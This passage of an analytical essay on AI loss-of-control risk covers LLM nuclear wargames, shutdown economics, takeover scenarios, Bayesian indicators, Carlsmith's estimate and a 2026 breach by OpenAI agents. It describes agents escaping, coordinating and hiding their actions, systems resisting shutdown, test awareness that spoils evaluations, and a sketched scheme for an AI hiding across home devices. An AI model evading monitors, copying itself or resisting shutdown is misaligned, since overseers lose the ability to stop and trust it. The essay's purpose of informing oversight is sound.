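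Human control can also become very weak. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after a strike had killed the country's leaders. If the system lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. The officers would still have made the decision, but with very little information and almost nobody to consult.

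### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

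At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, the kind that destroy a country. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

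Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne couldn't fully isolate the deadlines' effect. Still, someone who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

The game's rules help explain these results, because the side that escalated further in each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Real leaders can also gain by threatening more than their opponents, but they don't receive a fixed reward for it.

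Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test and collected many more answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models each answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

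Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using them. The models were also inconsistent, which would limit their usefulness as advisers in a crisis. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

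The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of games and the second a share of single answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would have included it ($1-0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$). The rules and the pressure of a long contest could explain much of the remaining difference.

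Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn against treating such games as forecasts. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game between language models yields data only about language models. The models' training data is also skewed, because nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

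These games can't predict what a president would do, but data about language models is useful if officials are going to ask them for advice. That advice is no less aggressive because a model learned its aggression from books. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how human experts would have answered Jensen and colleagues' questions, so the tests can't establish whether the models are more aggressive than people. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The results are good reasons to test an AI adviser repeatedly and under time pressure before relying on it, but they don't show how likely a nuclear war is.

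### The case for oversight

Most oversight doesn't depend on one officer guessing correctly. Developers can release a system in stages so that faults appear while few people rely on it, as Waymo's withdrawal from freeways showed. Operators can keep dangerous equipment, such as a pump, on a separate network with no connection to anything an AI system can reach, so the system can't send it commands.

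People can also cut the power. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and if a technician opens a switch and padlocks it, no software can close it again. Gruetzemacher builds on this idea, arguing that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. He proposes hand-operated shutdown controls for power supplies, and autonomous machines whose hardware rejects any command without a valid cryptographic authorisation.

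Legal liability for the harm their machines do also gives companies a reason to look for faults before anyone gets hurt, and regulators can order a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars over its Autopilot driver-assistance system and corrected them with a software update, so most owners didn't have to visit a garage.

These measures make a strong case in combination, because an AI system would have to get past several of them at once. But they can also fail at the same time. Tesla's recall used the same channel that an intruder would want to control. Networks meant to be separate often have some connection. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated Iranian nuclear equipment on USB sticks. Liability is a poor deterrent if the harm would bankrupt the company many times over, or if nobody would be left to sue.

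### What it costs to switch something off

A stop can work perfectly and still be too expensive to use. Suppose officials think there is a probability $p$ that an AI system is out of control. If it is, it will do harm $L$ unless they shut it down, and the shutdown itself will do harm $C$. If the shutdown would work, they should order it when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If shutting down a system would do a hundredth of the harm it might prevent, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify it. If the shutdown would do half the harm it might prevent, officials should wait until they are at least 50% sure. A shutdown does more harm when more people depend on the system, so officials need more time to gather enough evidence to justify one.

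During the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983, the safe choice was to do nothing until somebody had confirmed them. But doing nothing about an AI system that is copying itself or taking over equipment lets it continue, so officials who had learned from Petrov to distrust a sudden alarm might wait too long.

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. The mildest shuts down at most a single data centre. The next restricts networks, computing or robots on a wider scale. The most extreme shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He thinks only near-certainty of something worse could justify such a shutdown, and admits that this certainty may not come quickly.

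Preparation lowers $C$. A shutdown is less deadly, and therefore easier to order, when a hospital has a month of generator fuel or a water company's staff practise running the pumps by hand. Such preparation would also help in an ordinary storm, so it is easier to fund than most measures against rogue AI.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where recovery is either extremely costly or impossible, and Gruetzemacher argues that the two cases call for different plans. If recovery is possible, people need a way to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. Otherwise, the only useful work is to make sure beforehand that the situation can't arise.

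Containment means cutting off what the AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Removing the threat is a separate step, because restoring the power may also restore the system. With an accident like the Flash Crash, it may be enough to disconnect the programs that were reacting to one another. An adversarial system might have hidden parts of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles it once people relax. (One proposal is to release another AI to hunt it down, but Gruetzemacher notes that the hunter might need as much freedom as its prey.)

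No AI system is known to have done anything like this, and the scheme has many steps that could fail. But it shows how recovery could become harder, and perhaps impossible, as a system spreads. A system that has just escaped may still be running on a few identifiable computers, and disconnecting them could stop it. Once it has money, human helpers and copies in many countries, no single government can reach all of it.

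The framework has a large gap because it deliberately leaves out detection and verification. It begins after people know that something is wrong and what it is, and finding that out was the hard part in Ohio and at NORAD. Responders may also be unable to tell whether recovery would be costly or impossible, so they would have to act as though it were possible. Although Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, circuit breakers are not much use against it because there may never be a sudden change to trip them.

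For now, though, AI systems depend on people to keep the electricity on, so people could probably stop even a system they couldn't find by cutting the power, if they were willing to endure the outage.

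## What evidence would tell the scenarios apart

A government that expects a hostile AI system should practise cutting the power to data centres, while one that expects accidents should keep networks separate and stagger software updates. None of these measures would protect citizens from a government that used the machines against them. The right precautions therefore depend on which danger is coming, but several of the dangers would look much the same in their early years, with more robots, more software agents and fewer people supervising each one.

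### Five scenarios

In a *takeover*, one general AI system brings about the Skynet-style outcome. If a takeover is coming, agents should go beyond their instructions for longer and hide it better over the next few years. Some should keep money, logins or computers after their developers have tried to remove them. Training against the behaviour should make it harder to spot without ending it. However, a system whose plan involved waiting would behave well until it estimated that it was very likely to succeed, so a takeover could also follow several years of excellent test results.

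In a *linked failure*, systems that depend on one another break down together without any of them having that goal, as the trading programs did in 2010. If this scenario is right, outages should get larger and spread from one company to another, usually because the companies share a model, a cloud service or an update. Repairs should work once engineers find the fault, because no system is resisting them.

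In the *domination* scenario, people use linked systems to control other people. The systems follow orders, and whoever held the off switch could shut them down. If this scenario is unfolding, we should see smaller numbers of police and soldiers become able to watch and coerce larger populations over the next few years, and governments press suppliers to remove restrictions from their models.

In *growing dependence*, people hand over work and decisions until they can no longer take back control, without any single decisive event. We would expect staff to get out of practice at running equipment by hand, reviews of AI decisions to get shorter, and a shutdown to cost more each year. For a long time, these signs would be hard to distinguish from those of a successful new technology.

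In *slow correction*, integration takes decades and people fix faults as they appear. Evidence for this scenario would be that robots spread no faster than companies can test and repair them, serious incidents become rarer per hour of use, and companies withdraw faulty machines while there are still only thousands of them, as Waymo did on freeways.

These five scenarios don't cover every possibility. Integration could be fast and correction could still work, which would be the best result for anyone who wants household robots. One scenario can also make another easier, since a government that automates its police to dominate its citizens has built the machines that a takeover would need. To assign probabilities, it helps to fix a date and ask which scenario will best describe the world by then, so that only one can be true.

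### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose someone gives a takeover a 5% chance. Investigators then discover that an agent kept a hidden copy of itself running on rented servers for a month after its developer thought it was gone. The more surprising this discovery would be if no takeover were coming, the more it should raise the estimate.

Say that such a discovery within three years has a 40% chance if a takeover is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Out of 1,000 worlds like this one, a takeover is coming in 50, and 20 of those produce a hidden copy. So do 95 of the other 950. That makes 115 worlds with a hidden copy, and a takeover is coming in 20 of them, or about 17%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, where $T$ is the takeover and $E$ the evidence:

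$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)+P(E\mid \text{not }T)\,P(\text{not }T)}=\frac{0.4\times0.05}{0.4\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx 0.17$$

The size of the change in the estimate depends only on the ratio of 40% to 10%. Evidence with an 80% chance in one case and a 20% chance in the other would also raise the estimate from 5% to 17%. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves it at 5%, however alarming the evidence looks. A warehouse run entirely by humanoid robots would barely change the estimate, because nearly every scenario includes one sooner or later.

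Silence counts too, though less. If three years pass and nobody finds a hidden copy, the estimate should fall from 5% to about 3.4%.

Someone who reads two reports of the same discovery may count them as two pieces of evidence. A discovery that is four times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't should raise a 5% estimate of a takeover to only about 17%, even if two reports describe it. A second, independent discovery of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 46%.

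In the calculation, "otherwise" covers all the other scenarios, and one of them may explain the evidence better than the one being tested. For example, a million robotaxis might stop at the same moment. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of such a stoppage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Linked failure | 20% | 75% | 37.5% |
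| Domination | 15% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Growing dependence | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow correction | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The stoppage would look like the opening of a *Terminator* film, but it would not raise the probability of a takeover. It would raise the probability of linked failure and lower that of domination and slow correction.

### What to watch

| Indicator | What it favours | What it cannot separate | Who measures it now |
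|---|---|---|---|
| Robots working unsupervised | A fast rise counts against slow correction | The four dangerous scenarios from one another | The International Federation of Robotics, Omdia and IDC count machines; operators know how often people step in |
| Fleets under common control | Linked failure most, then takeover and domination | An accident from an attack, until somebody finds the cause | Regulators in Texas and California, for driverless cars; manufacturers, for their own machines |
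| Weapons acting without approval | Domination and linked failure | A weapon that obeys a bad order from one that ignores a good one | Armies, mostly in secret; analysts who examine wrecks |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Takeover, if they persist as models improve | A lasting conflict from a training fault that developers can fix | Developers, and METR after the Hugging Face breach |
| Time to detection | Short times favour slow correction; long ones favour takeover | Good behaviour from good hiding | Developers and victims, usually after an incident |
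| Success of stop tests | Refusals favour takeover; stops that work but cost too much favour growing dependence | Slow correction from domination, since both predict success | Palisade Research and developers, for software |
| Supply chains running without people | Growing dependence, and a takeover that could last | Ordinary cost-cutting from either | Labour statistics and industry surveys, indirectly |

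Robot counts are the easiest of these figures to obtain but among the least informative. Hours of work per human intervention would be a better measure, because a million robots that each need help every ten minutes still depend on close human supervision.

Researchers who study loss of control may pay little attention to such counts. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) leaves narrow systems such as self-driving cars out of its agenda. It does propose simulations that would give early warning if general-purpose vision models let many more people misuse drones. This division makes sense for a research agenda, but the convergence argument is about what happens when a general system is combined with a fleet of vehicles.

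Weapons that fire without human approval are a dreadful sign for the future of war, but they are fairly weak evidence of a takeover. When an army releases a drone to choose its own targets, the drone is carrying out the army's decision. The evidence would point to a takeover if the drone kept attacking after its commanders withdrew the order and engineers ruled out a broken radio.

#### Unauthorised actions

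The rate at which agents take unauthorised actions is the most useful indicator for premise 4, if somebody tracks it over several generations of models. The reasoning comes from a 40-expert UN panel's September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face breach, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Random mistakes usually become rarer as a system becomes more competent, but a system whose goal conflicts with its user's becomes better at pursuing that goal.

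If agents overstep their instructions less often per million hours of work as they become more capable, most of the earlier cases were probably errors or faults that training could correct. If the rate stays level or rises, and the actions become more elaborate, a takeover becomes more likely. The raw number of incidents is weak evidence, because it will rise whenever companies run more agents or report incidents more honestly.

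Nobody has a complete count of incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern. Airlines solved a similar problem by pooling reports of near misses, including embarrassing ones. AI companies have more reason to keep their reports private, because a report can reveal how they train their models.

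#### Detection times

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. Average detection times can hide this because they leave out the worst cases, the agents that are never caught. If ten agents misbehave, and their developer catches six after five days each and never catches the other four, its average detection time will be five days.

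Staged incidents let a company measure how much its monitors miss. If its own testers secretly plant 100 unauthorised actions and the monitors find 90, the company knows it missed ten. The result holds only for the kinds of action the testers thought of, and OpenAI's agents found a way out that OpenAI had not planned for. Still, a fall in the share of staged incidents found would be a warning that an average of known cases could not give.

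Outsiders sometimes notice a change before experts do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Tracking public complaints about services that nobody can run by hand any more could be a similarly easy way to measure growing dependence.

#### Stop tests

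In tests, some AI systems have refused to shut down, and clearer instructions have removed some of these refusals. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN panel's preliminary assessment in July 2026 also found cases of systems resisting shutdown, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Nobody can guarantee that a human employee will follow instructions either, but an AI agent, unlike an employee, could copy itself.

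If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, so showing that it refuses less than once in 10,000 shutdowns takes about 30,000 trials without a refusal. Even that many trials are weak evidence if the system detects that it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo found that the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well its goals matched its developers'.

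A stop test should also measure how the shutdown affects people. If a water company switches off its AI system for a weekend and the taps keep running, the town isn't yet dependent on it. If the company cancels the test because nobody remembers how to set the valves, that is strong evidence of growing dependence, even though the AI has done nothing wrong.

#### Supply chains

An unstaffed mine would be ambiguous evidence, since its owners may only want to save on wages. It would be much stronger evidence if mines, power stations and chip plants all ran for a year without anyone on site. That would weaken the argument that an AI can't risk a conflict with the people who maintain it, but it wouldn't suggest that any AI would seek one.

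### How to build an estimate from stages

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequency. Instead, people usually break a takeover into stages, estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known example. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them carry out those plans. He then estimated the probability of each of six stages.

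| What would have to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do, for example, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
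| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

$$0.65\times0.8\times0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx 0.05$$

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

His catastrophe is broader than a Skynet-style outcome. His stages include cases that premise 3 would exclude, because systems that control humanity's money and laws could permanently take power from it without a physical attack. The stages also don't mention phones or robots. To estimate the chance of a Skynet-style outcome, someone would have to judge how many of these takeovers would involve catastrophic force.

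Small changes in the probabilities change the result a lot. If the first five were each ten percentage points lower, the result would be about 2%, and if they were each ten points higher, it would be about 12%. Carlsmith's own high-end figures give about 40%. Few people can tell 65% confidence from 75%, so the 5% estimate is more useful for showing what he thinks matters than as a measurement.

#### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

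Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier stages have happened, which people find very hard to imagine. To judge the fifth stage, a reader has to picture a world where AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, but may keep picturing today's world with its chatbots. It isn't obvious whether this makes the reader's estimate too low or too high, because that much damage would show how dangerous the systems were but would also frighten governments into action.

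Caution also compounds. Someone who thinks each of six stages is 80% likely, but writes down 60% to be safe, gets about 5% for all six instead of 26%, even though he may feel he has been only slightly cautious.

The estimate also depends on which outcome is divided into stages, because dividing either disaster or safety this way makes it look unlikely. Suppose a good outcome requires people to pass six tests, such as noticing the danger, agreeing on a response and carrying it out, with a 90% chance of passing each. They would pass all six only 53% of the time.

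Dividing a disaster into stages is still useful because a vivid story can seem likely just because it is detailed. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable, and estimating a probability for each stage exposes this. Carlsmith also restated his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. The number of stages therefore probably didn't keep his answer low, although he knew his first answer when he calculated the second.

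He also examined only one route to catastrophe and says so. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^3\approx 14\%$$

His stages leave out domination by people and a linked failure between armies. But adding routes to the list doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, because many supposedly separate routes depend on the same thing, such as an AI's ability to deceive its operators, and would all fail without it.

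#### What new evidence does to the product

Dividing an estimate into stages shows how much a discovery could matter. If some future event made Carlsmith's fourth stage certain and his other 2021 figures stayed the same, the total would rise only from about 5% to 8%, because evidence that systems seek power doesn't establish that people would fail to stop them. If the first stage were also certain, the total would be about 12%.

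Some of what was forecast has already been observed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines a closely related argument, which has as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. That makes stages involving deception more likely, though recognising a test is much easier than fooling the testers for years.

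### What experts guess

People in the AI industry call their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has said 10% to 20%. LeCun thinks any figure is a wild guess, but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

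People's estimates of AI risk refer to different outcomes. Some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and the estimates often include people using AI to make weapons. Many also don't specify a time period. The same person could reasonably give 2% for extinction by 2040 and 20% for a loss of control at any time.

Different definitions can't explain the whole range of estimates. To move to 99.99%, someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% would need evidence about 90,000 times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. That would take more than eight independent discoveries as strong as the hidden copy. Since these people have read much of the same research, they must have started from very different views or disagree deeply about what the research shows.

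Survey estimates are less extreme. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one form of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording alone seems to have made a large difference.

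In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The groups barely moved closer after months of discussion, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it is hard to know how far their accuracy extends to forecasts for 2100. The tournament also predates the agents that caused the Hugging Face breach.

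Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He is right, and this applies to his own figure too. A guess is too rough to decide between 12% and 15%, but it can still be useful if it shows that somebody considers the danger closer to one in ten than one in a million, because those probabilities call for different policies.

Forecasts about the indicators would be easier to check. Brooks could score his predictions about robots because he attached dates to them. A researcher who gives takeover a 20% chance and somebody who gives it 0.1% could likewise each predict how often agents will refuse to stop in 2028. If their predictions differed, the results would show whose was closer. If they agreed, their dispute would be about events after 2028, and no test before then could settle it.

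### What the breach changes

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. AI agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't recover from unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. They had deceived people and disabled oversight mainly in laboratory experiments, and they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world.

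The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May, two months before the breach, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It similarly concluded that experiments on self-copying, shutdown resistance and agents that improve their own software gave early evidence about "specific component capabilities", not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. The distinction is sound, because showing that one robot can turn a valve and another can read a gauge doesn't show that they can run a power station without staff.

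Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added a route that doesn't depend on escape. People are already deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, some of which earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The report describes credible fears among scientists that such systems could become like an invasive species online. An agent that nobody is trying to contain doesn't have to defeat its developer's security, but it would still have to survive if people later tried to get rid of it.

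In the UN panel's July press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His statement seems to contradict the February report, which he chaired, because the two define loss of control differently. The panel defines it as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February report also required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

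OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days under the panel's definition, but not under the stricter one, because Hugging Face shut out the last of them two days after the break-in and nobody has shown that any survived elsewhere. The main point of the February judgement therefore still stands, but some of the reasons for it have weakened. Agents coordinated for days on real servers, got round obstacles and tried to hide what they had done, so these abilities can no longer be described as found only in the laboratory.

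The panel's conclusion should not count as fully independent confirmation of the other two, because the three reports have overlapping authors and sources. Bengio led the February report, sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the panel. Dozens of other experts contributed to each report, so the overlap is no reason to dismiss them.

The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It offers two readings of the breach, which favour different scenarios. The more immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Several safeguards failed at once, including network isolation, login handling and monitoring. If that was the main problem, ordinary engineering can fix it, as the slow correction scenario predicts. The graver possibility is that current training gives agents their own goals and teaches them to conceal what they do. If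 so, better security would not remove the cause.

The breach was more likely to happen if a takeover is coming than if it isn't, but carelessness and pressure to score well could have produced it in almost any scenario. Twice as likely seems more reasonable than four times as likely, and would raise a starting estimate of 5% for the chance of a takeover to about 10%. Someone who already expected agents to cheat when given impossible tasks should raise their estimate less.

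Evidence that could distinguish the two readings should arrive fairly soon. AI companies tightened their test environments after the summer, as Verma notes, so fewer agents should escape whichever reading is right. The number that try to escape is more informative. If new models stop trying when developers train them to report impossible tasks, the fault was correctable. If they keep trying, or stop only when they can tell they are being watched, the training itself is producing the conflict.
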